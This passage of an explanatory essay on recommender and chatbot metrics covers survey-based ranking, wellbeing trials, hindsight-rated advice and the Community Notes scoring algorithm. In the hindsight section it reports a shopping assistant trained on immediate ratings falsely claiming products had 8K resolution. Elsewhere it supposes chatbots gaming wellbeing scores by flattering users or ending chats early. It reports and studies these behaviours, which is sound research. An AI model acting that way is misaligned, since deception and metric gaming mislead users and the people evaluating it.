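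Weighting only corrects for traits the company records, such as age, region and activity. If people dissatisfied with the feed dismiss the survey more often than contented people of the same age and habits, the weighted result will still overstate satisfaction. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model that also adjusts for which items people get to see. After it went live on a platform, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The predictions were evidently useful, but these figures don't measure how much bias remained.

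The next step is to train a model on the answers. Bakhshi and colleagues counted the two favourable answers as 1 and the two unfavourable ones as 0, and left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. The model's inputs included the ranker's existing predictions of engagement, facts about the video and signs of negative feedback. For every viewer $u$ and video $i$, it estimates $\hat p_s(u,i)$, the probability of a favourable answer, even if that viewer has never seen a survey. Meta has done something similar with Facebook's "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, so the feed takes account of what people would probably have pressed, even if they seldom press either.

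The ranking score then gets two extra terms:

$$\text{score}'(u,i) = \text{score}(u,i) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat p_s > 0.76\} - \beta\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat p_s < 0.38\}\,(0.38 - \hat p_s).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the company chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A confident favourable prediction adds a fixed bonus to the score. An unfavourable prediction subtracts a penalty that grows as the probability falls, and anything in between does not change the score.

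Under X's August weights, the provoking post scored 0.177 and the liked post 0.132. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.5$, if the survey model predicts a 20% chance of a favourable answer for the provoking post and 80% for the liked post, their scores become 0.087 and 0.152, and the liked post ranks first. If the model instead predicts 35% for the provoking post, its score falls only to 0.162 and it still ranks first.

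Meta set the two thresholds by how often the model was right. Its favourable predictions were correct 80% of the time above 0.76, while its unfavourable predictions were correct only 60% of the time below 0.38. Up to 40% of penalties therefore applied to videos that the viewer would not have rated unfavourably.

Finally, Meta compared users who got the new score with users who kept the old one. Over 14 days, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Two weeks is also a short test, given that the effects of quality terms at Facebook and YouTube changed direction after months.

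### Which question to ask

Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found a gap between liking a post and calling it good for the world. They had found another between users' answers when asked whether a post made them angry and when asked whether it would make people angry. They also had trouble getting ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. For example, users can easily say that a post was "worth your time", so the question doesn't separate good posts from very good ones. This is why YouTube has used a scale that ran from "not good" through three kinds of "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

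YouTube says long-term viewer satisfaction is one of its recommender's two goals, and its *Recommendations* page lists satisfaction surveys among the things the system learns from. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company trains a model on the survey responses to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive". Both may be right, since the workshop drew staff from large companies who were already interested in the subject.

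Predicting the answers is difficult. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Meta seems to have done better on Facebook Reels, where it asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Its earlier rules of thumb classified 59.5% of answers correctly, and its new model classified 71.5% correctly. Meta's precision and recall figures imply that about 39% of answers counted as a match, so always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The same figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the new model's predictions and the answers.

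In a test on more than 10 million users, the Reels model raised high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ones by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. Meta had trained the model on the same survey question, so the better ratings show mainly that the training worked. The higher engagement is more informative, because it suggests that a company can match people's interests without losing activity.

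At the time of the workshop, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking helps retention, though several platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with retention. Bakhshi and colleagues have since compared three survey questions. They used 28 days of engagement and other data to predict whether a user would come back the next day, then added the user's answer about a single video.

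| Answer added to the prediction | Correct, all users | Correct, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Does it match your interests? | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| How likely are you to return for more like this? | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. But people answer it by forecasting their own use, so it has the same weakness as return visits as a measure of benefit. Someone who hates gambling clips but can't stay away from them could truthfully answer "very likely".

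Facebook's "good or bad for the world" surveys have the opposite problem, because they don't ask readers what they want. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the company trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in the feed, but sessions and time spent held up, and the company approved the change. A spokesman said that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

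Sessions may have dropped because users missed posts they enjoyed but thought bad for other people, or because they no longer saw posts they had found hard to stop reading. Asking the same users whether they had wanted to see the posts would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Companies can also choose a survey question for the answers they expect. Cunningham and colleagues report that former Facebook employees have claimed the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A platform that wants to demote certain posts can try wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding one that supports the decision. The demotion may still be justified. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. But answers to a question chosen this way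 are weak evidence that users wanted the change.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order. They rated the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about each political side.

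The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They left readers angrier (by 0.27), more anxious (0.12) and sadder (0.09), but also happier (0.12). One would expect all four to increase if the ranking depends more on how strongly people react than on whether the reaction is positive or negative. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back.

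Readers were less keen to see political tweets chosen by the algorithm than those in the chronological feed (−0.18 standard deviations). Of the algorithm's political tweets, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the author's political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection (+0.06), so it must have done reasonably well on nonpolitical tweets.

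These differences are modest, and the survey measured how people felt after each tweet, not lasting attitudes. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. But people spend more time on Twitter with the algorithmic feed even though they don't want the political tweets it selects, so usage figures would have hidden what the audit found.

Milli and colleagues then worked out what people would have seen if their own answers had determined the ranking. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no". The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than the algorithm's, and more happiness.

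Most of the fall in hostility came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents. This reduced attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. The new feed also did not differ significantly from the algorithm's in how it made readers feel about either side. The fear that stated preferences lead to echo chambers therefore has some support. A Democrat can consistently say no to Republican insults and yes to Democratic ones, and a feed built on those preferences will show only the Democratic insults.

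Milli and colleagues avoided much of this with a small change, breaking ties against hostile tweets instead of at random. Hostile tweets became much rarer, and the share of tweets from the reader's own side didn't grow. Answers on a three-point scale produce many ties. If someone says yes to 14 of 20 tweets, their answers don't determine which four of the 14 to leave out, so a designer can drop the most hostile ones without overriding anything the person said.

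No one used these feeds, and Twitter's algorithm had already picked about half of the tweets available for them. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The exercise also used people's real answers. A platform would have to predict them, which would weaken both the benefits and the drawbacks. The narrowing may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues point to a Facebook study by Agan and others in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

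### Ranking by declared values

Surveys about individual posts need a steady supply of answers. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, instead had people state their general priorities, using the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' audit of X. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user's weight for each value runs from −1 to 1. The post's score is

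$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k(u)\,v_k(i),$$

where $v_k(i)$ is the post's rating for value $k$ and $w_k(u)$ is the user's weight. Suppose someone sets "caring" to 1 and "power" to −0.5. A post rated 4 for caring and 2 for power would then score 3.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 61.5% of the time. People can therefore recognise the effect of one stated priority fairly well, but they find combinations harder.

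The experiments tested only whether people could recognise a feed, which they can do without liking it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found that when people could move all 19 sliders, the order of their feeds had an average rank correlation of 0.06 with X's order, meaning that the two orders agreed on which of any two posts came first about 53% of the time. They conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation isn't enough to show this, because sorting the posts alphabetically would also give a correlation near zero with X's order.

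A declared value is also a cruder guide to what users want than an answer about a particular post. An appeal for flood victims gets the same high score on caring whether it is the first or the twentieth the reader has seen that day.

### Respectable answers

People may answer surveys with what they think they ought to want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted with what they engaged with. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with them more than with low-quality ones.

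The final sample of 20 can't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers had excluded four people who didn't have one. The criterion for a gap was also easy to meet. Participants met it if they engaged with low-quality news and gave that kind of post one coin or none, but even someone who spread the ten coins as evenly as possible over the eight posts would give six of them only one coin each.

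To give participants less reason to make themselves look good, the researchers then had them design a feed for one of three fictional young people. Participants favoured trustworthy sources, and their feeds had about as much political variety as a comparison feed ranked by engagement. This is more encouraging than Milli and colleagues' result, but choosing for somebody else also encourages respectable answers. One participant left out a dark story because "I don't think they need to deal with something like this". People who choose this way for a younger person may choose quite differently for themselves. The political variety might have a similar cause, since someone acting as a designer may feel obliged to be fair to both sides.

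Two participants wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust, and they ended up with one close to the engagement ranking.

### Whether behaviour is the more honest witness

A defender of engagement can reply that what people watch is better evidence of what they want than what they say. On this view, someone who asks for investigative journalism but watches football clips has shown that they want football, and a platform that serves them the journalism is catering to their self-image. They may also be right to want football after a day's work.

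But what people do depends heavily on how a company sets up the choice. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the option on, 0.72% did so. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. Either figure could be read as a revealed preference, yet one is nearly 50 times the other.

Survey answers also help predict what people will do. In Bakhshi and colleagues' data, one answer about one video improved the prediction of who would return, even though the model already used four weeks of behaviour. Careless or insincere answers would not have helped. This shows that people can forecast their own habits, but not that they are good judges of what benefits them.

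For most posts, what people do probably matches what they say they want, and engagement is the better signal because there is so much more of it. Where the two conflict, as they did over political tweets, survey answers deserve more weight, because people may well be engaging to argue or out of morbid curiosity. Platforms can combine the two by using trusted answers to interpret each kind of behaviour, much as the model of Twitter's notifications used the "See less often" button.

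### Surveys for chatbots

With thumbs buttons, users decide whether to respond and what they are rating. A considered survey would come later, and it would also let the developer choose whom to ask and what to ask about. If 1,000 people receive a reply and 12 press a thumbs button, a survey sent to a random 100 of the 1,000 will go to about 99 people who did not press one. The developer can also ask something specific, such as whether the reply left out an objection that the user later thought of.

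But even with a better sample and a sharper question, users can't report what they don't know. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels preferred the flattering replies even though they were answering a survey, not tapping a button in passing. Better sampling wouldn't have helped, because the researchers had ratings from both the flattered and the criticised participants. Meta's most predictive question would be an especially poor choice for a chatbot, since flattery also made people more inclined to return.

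The timing of a survey matters mainly because it changes what the user knows. A user who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant can say the same day whether the reply was clear and polite, but not whether the advice was good. If the restaurant later closes, they may still find it hard to tell bad advice from bad luck.

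## Measuring wellbeing and delayed outcomes

Besides surveying people about a post or a reply, researchers can ask them how they have been lately, without mentioning the system, and compare the answers of groups randomly assigned to different feeds or chatbots. This method can detect harms that users don't recognise, because someone can report sleeping badly without knowing whether a chatbot contributed.

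The simplest *wellbeing metric* is a life-satisfaction item, which asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale such as 0 to 10. Clinical questionnaires are more specific. The PHQ-8 asks how often in the past two weeks someone has had each of eight symptoms of depression, such as trouble sleeping or feeling like a failure. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 24. The GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way, for a total of 0 to 21. On either scale, 10 is the conventional threshold for moderate symptoms. Loneliness scales, such as the UCLA scale, ask how often people feel left out or lack companionship.

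### A check or a target

A company can check a finished system by adding these scales to an A/B test that runs for several weeks. It could also train a system to improve wellbeing, but training requires far more feedback than people can give through questionnaires. The system would therefore have to train on a faster proxy, such as a prediction of each user's later score based on what they do today.

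Even the check takes a lot of people, because the effects are small. Leaving Facebook altogether for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations (SD) in one large experiment, and a change to the ranking will usually do less. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $\delta = 0.05$ SD at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{15.7}{0.0025} \approx 6{,}300$$

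people, or about 12,600 in total. If only 2% of users answer the survey, the company has to ask 630,000. Measuring everyone beforehand helps. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the required number falls by about half. But an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

Academic trials are usually much smaller. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalised chatbots, had a planned sample of 380 people per version, enough to detect effects of 0.30 SD. A trial of that size has about a one-in-ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, so a small trial that finds no effect on wellbeing may have missed one that matters across hundreds of millions of users.

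Large platforms can survey 630,000 users, but training on the answers is harder because each score reflects everything that happened to the user before the survey. Someone who sees 250 posts a day will see more than 10,000 before a six-week survey, and may also have changed jobs or fallen ill. When a company compares two groups, random assignment averages out events like job changes and illnesses, but it doesn't show which posts did any good.

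A proxy gives an estimate for every post or conversation, but it can track something other than wellbeing. Suppose lonely people tend to chat late at night, so a model learns to predict loneliness from late-night use. A chatbot rewarded for lowering predicted loneliness could end every conversation at midnight. Predicted loneliness would fall, but the users would be as lonely as before. The company would need many experiments that measured both the proxy and wellbeing to find out whether changes that improve one also improve the other. Thirty experiments of the size above would take about 380,000 completed questionnaires and yield only thirty data points.

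### Readers felt worse without toxic posts

An obvious proxy for wellbeing is how unpleasant the content is, on the assumption that people who see fewer hostile posts will feel better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Facebook, X and Reddit in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*. They used a browser extension, similar to the one in the earlier study of toxicity and engagement, to hide posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.33. The content below usually moved up to fill the gap, so readers saw no sign that anything was missing.

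The researchers assigned 60% of participants to have toxic content hidden. Half of these used a version that also hid text describing opponents as inferior or less than human. Another 20% had nothing hidden, and for the other 20% the extension hid content at random, at about the same rate. Some participants took part during the 2024 US election campaign and others in mid-2025. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 used the extension and completed the survey six weeks later.

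Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and almost none of what the treated groups saw. Yet symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD in the treated groups relative to the controls, or about 0.7 points on the GAD-7 and 0.9 on the PHQ-8. About 31% of the whole sample had at least moderate symptoms on either scale at the start, and treatment raised that share by 12 percentage points. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. Symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher after twelve weeks, though that estimate is less precise.

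Hiding random posts had no significant effect on symptoms. The estimate was −0.08 SD, and the margin of error excludes a harm as large as 0.15 SD. It is therefore unlikely that people felt worse merely because they had less to read. Treated participants were also no more likely than the others to say their experience of social media had changed, so they probably weren't reporting what they thought the researchers expected.

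Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that the filter removed social contact along with hostility. A furious post from a friend shows what the friend cares about and that other people are arguing about the same things. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from personal accounts rather than pages and public figures. It was 0.17 SD for heavy Facebook users and 0.21 SD for heavy X users, but close to zero for political independents and for heavy users of Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships.

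Much of the hidden political content came from the reader's own side. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favoured the reader's party, 11% favoured the other, and the rest were unclear. Another possible explanation is that people feel better about themselves when they see others behaving badly. Treated participants rated themselves less favourably compared with others, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

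The explanation is less certain than the main result. The researchers did not randomly assign people to have more friends in their feeds, so people who had more may differ in other ways. The loneliness figure comes from 342 observations of about 171 people, each surveyed twice, because the researchers added the question partway through. When they included answers from the first wave's twelve-week survey, the estimate fell to 0.21 SD.

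The main result may also overstate the effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. In a study of this size, an estimate has to reach about 0.10 SD to be significant, so if the true effect is smaller, any significant estimate will exaggerate it. The estimated harm from losing 8% of a feed is more than twice the estimated benefit of leaving Facebook, which would be surprising if true.

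Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues add that they measured only the readers, not the people whom toxic posts attack or the violence that hate speech can encourage. They don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating. The extension also worked only in desktop browsers, and a few months is a short time for people to adapt. They suggest covering toxic posts with a warning that people can click past, letting users set their own thresholds, or filtering friends' posts more lightly than public figures' posts.

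The experiment is strong evidence against using the tone of content as a stand-in for its effect on the reader. Reading a friend's angry rant or a friend's account of a dying parent can leave people better off.

### Leaving the platform

In *deactivation experiments*, researchers pay people to stop using a platform and compare them with people who keep using it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran one before the 2020 US election, described in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. Leaving Instagram for six weeks improved the index by 0.041 SD. In exploratory analyses, the benefit of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram came mainly from women under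 25. An earlier experiment, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite, found that four weeks without Facebook in 2018 improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD.

The findings that people feel better without Facebook but worse without its toxic posts can both be right. People who leave get their time back and stop comparing their lives with other people's holiday photographs. People with filtered feeds still make those comparisons and spend much of the same time scrolling, but they see less of their friends' activity. This could explain both findings if the comparisons do more harm than contact with friends does good.

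Participants in deactivation experiments know what they have given up, a weakness that the toxicity experiment mostly avoids. Someone who believes that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. The results are also little help in deciding how to rank a feed, since they combine the effects of everything on the platform. Changing only the ranking may do very little for wellbeing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative feeds, found no effect on it.

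### Chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first long trials of chatbots and wellbeing, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and compulsive use.

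People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, less social, more dependent on it and more compulsive in their use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But people chose how long to chat, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week might become lonelier and chat more as a result. Loneliness fell very slightly on average, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the fall could have been seasonal.

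The randomised comparisons are more useful, though they don't identify a single best design. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were less lonely than those who typed, at equal amounts of use. The voices also led people to chat for longer, by up to 42% for the expressive one, so comparing people at equal amounts of use leaves out part of the voices' effect.

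Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a larger trial at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to acting very eager for a relationship, and had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for a month. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People also grew sadder about conversations ending, more so with the warm versions. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

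The warm versions also improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones did. After a month, they had made no measurable difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, with a margin of error of ±0.05 SD). A developer who used ratings or mood after each chat as a proxy for wellbeing would still have chosen a warm version.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but with about 100 students per group, the trial could reliably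 detect only fairly large differences, of around 0.4 SD or more.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was small (p = 0.03) but lasted at least two weeks after they resumed using AI. As with Facebook, participants knew what they had given up, which may have affected their answers.

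Of these users, 84% used AI mainly for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help they would normally have got from a chatbot. If chatbot use harms people by replacing such conversations, that harm can't show up in ratings of replies, however honest or well timed the ratings are. For example, every answer about a spreadsheet may have been correct and welcome, even though the user missed a conversation with a colleague by asking the chatbot.

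OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cares less about time spent than about whether users have done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. That is a better goal than longer conversations, but Zhao and colleagues' participants could have done what they came for every day. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later added emotional reliance to the standard tests for new models, and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. At the 900 million weekly users given in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the same share would be about 1.35 million people. That update also announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. All these tests check whether the model responds as clinicians think it should, not whether its users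 are better off a month later.

### Rating advice after the outcome

Wellbeing scales are poorly suited to judging a single piece of advice. A developer can instead keep the satisfaction rating but ask for it later, once the user knows how things turned out. Real outcomes can take months, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

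A rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. Let $s$ be the facts that the user doesn't yet know, such as whether a television has the right screen, and let $U(s)$ be what the user's decision is worth given those facts. The two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after talking to the chatbot and $P$ is the simulator's view of the world. A chatbot can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making the user too hopeful. It can't raise $V_{\text{later}}$ that way, because the simulator doesn't take the chatbot's word for anything.

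Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A larger Llama model played the customers, decided what to buy, simulated the outcome and chose between pairs of conversations. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when a suitable option was available for $600 scored 0.75.

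When customers rated the assistant before seeing the outcome, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. One customer wanted an 8K television, and the assistant falsely claimed that two of the three on offer had that resolution. An assistant trained on ratings given after the outcome said none of the three did.

The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, each with a requirement to meet. Participants rated the assistant after making their decision. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

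| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally happy with both assistants, so no survey at that point would have revealed the difference. The participants weren't spending their own money, though, and a product's features are unusually easy to check. A simulator can look up a screen's resolution in a table, which it can't do for something like a sister's response to an apology.

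The method also depends on the simulator being roughly accurate. Liang and colleagues note that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, even if they are inaccurate, but it can still learn to give advice that suits those inaccuracies. In the restaurant example, suppose a user who invested would rate the flattering reply 0.9 if the restaurant thrived and 0.2 if it closed. A user who took the candid advice and kept their savings would rate that reply 0.3 if the restaurant thrived without them and 0.8 if it closed. The candid reply has the higher expected rating only if the simulator predicts a chance of closure above 50%. A simulator that underestimated this chance could therefore train the chatbot to flatter, even with no deception involved.

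In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated a person whose loneliness drifts over time and for whom repeated short-term comfort adds to a store of harm. An agent trained on engagement learned to give immediate relief without improving the person's underlying state. Adorno and colleagues argue for training on wellbeing instead. The result illustrates how engagement and wellbeing can diverge, but it depends on the assumption that comfort does cumulative harm. If comfort gave people the confidence to call a friend, an agent trained on engagement might do them good. Kirk and colleagues' trial offers only weak support for cumulative harm. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 SD), but no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only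 once.

### Objections to optimising wellbeing

People disagree about what wellbeing is, and the scales cover only part of it. Someone who is caring for a dying parent, or campaigning against a war, may score badly on the PHQ-8 and not want to live any other way. The scales can also conflict. Personal conversations with ChatGPT, for example, made people lonelier but less dependent, and a company that trained on both measures would have to decide how to weigh one against the other. Experts don't settle such questions reliably either. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Disagreement matters less when a company uses the scales only as a check, since a rise in depression after a change to the feed is a reason to investigate on almost any view of a good life.

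A company that trained on wellbeing would also be managing its users' moods. It could make people calmer by hiding news of a famine, and they might never find out. The toxicity experiment shows this is plausible, because the filter changed how people felt without their noticing it. A company isn't entitled to decide privately how its users should feel, even though engagement ranking also influences moods and nobody chose its effects for the users' benefit. Letting people choose their own filters, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest, answers more of this objection than a better wellbeing scale would.

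Companies can also game a wellbeing score. Suppose 800 users of an app average 4 on the PHQ-8 and another 200 average 15, for an overall average of 6.2. If half of the unhappy group leave, the average falls to 5.2, although nobody feels any better. This apparent one-point improvement is as large as the harm in the toxicity experiment. The remedy is to keep surveying everyone assigned to each version, including those who quit. A chatbot trained on the score could also learn to improve it by telling users how much better they seem just before they receive the questionnaire.

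Keeping the score out of training removes that incentive for the chatbot, but the company can still game the check by testing many versions. If it tests 20 versions with no effect on wellbeing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement.

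## Ranking by approval across divides

Surveys and wellbeing scales ask people for better information. *Bridging-based ranking* instead uses the approval people already express, but adds it up differently, favouring items that win approval from people who usually disagree. A post that both Democrats and Republicans moderately like can then outrank one that delights only Democrats. The researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed the method in 2022 as an alternative to engagement ranking. A year later, Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extended it from feeds to other systems, including governance.

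Twitter had meanwhile built a version for a narrower task. In 2021 it launched Birdwatch, since renamed Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes to add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm that decides which notes the public sees.

### How Community Notes scores a note

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

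$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall tendency to rate notes helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's is $f_n$. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's *intercept*, which serves as its score.

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from how similarly they rate the same notes. It is not given data on who is on the left or the right, but the viewpoints it infers correlate closely with politics.

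The algorithm fits the model by finding numbers that predict the actual ratings well, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.15 compared with 0.03), so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can, and the intercept mostly captures approval that viewpoint doesn't explain.

For example, suppose $\mu + i_u = 0.2$ for every rater, and viewpoints are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters. The last two columns show the values the model would approach if many more people rated each note in the same proportions.

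| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Intercept | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Note C | 10 of 10 | no ratings | 0.13 | −0.67 |

Notes A and B both have 80% helpful ratings, but B's intercept is twice as high. For A, the model has to satisfy $0.2 + i_n - f_n = 1$ for the left-leaning raters and $0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0$ for the right-leaning ones, which gives $i_n = 0.3$. Another 90 approving votes from the left would not change A's intercept, because it depends on the average of the two camps' average ratings.

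Note C shows why the penalties differ. Any values with $i_n - f_n = 0.8$ fit its ratings perfectly, so the choice among them depends on the penalties. With the unequal penalties, viewpoint accounts for five-sixths of the 0.8 and the intercept is 0.13, rather than the 0.40 that equal penalties would give.

That would have been just enough, since the public sees a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below is labelled "not helpful", and a note in between is labelled "needs more ratings". Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would also have let note C through. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X now also requires the note's viewpoint to be between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

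The penalty on intercepts also holds back notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that it has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings that pull the intercept toward zero. With $k$ real ratings, an intercept that would eventually reach $r$ is only about

$$\frac{k}{k+9}\,r.$$

Note B has only ten ratings, so its score is 0.32 and it stays hidden. It needs a total of 18 ratings of the same quality to appear, and a note whose score approaches 0.5 as ratings accumulate needs 36.

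In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the algorithm ran twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched a note's eventual label less than 66% of the time, as well as people who had written poor notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They were meant to exclude careless and malicious raters, but they also excluded people who sincerely and often disagreed with the consensus, so the agreement that remained was partly among people who already tended to agree.

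### The votes need a direction

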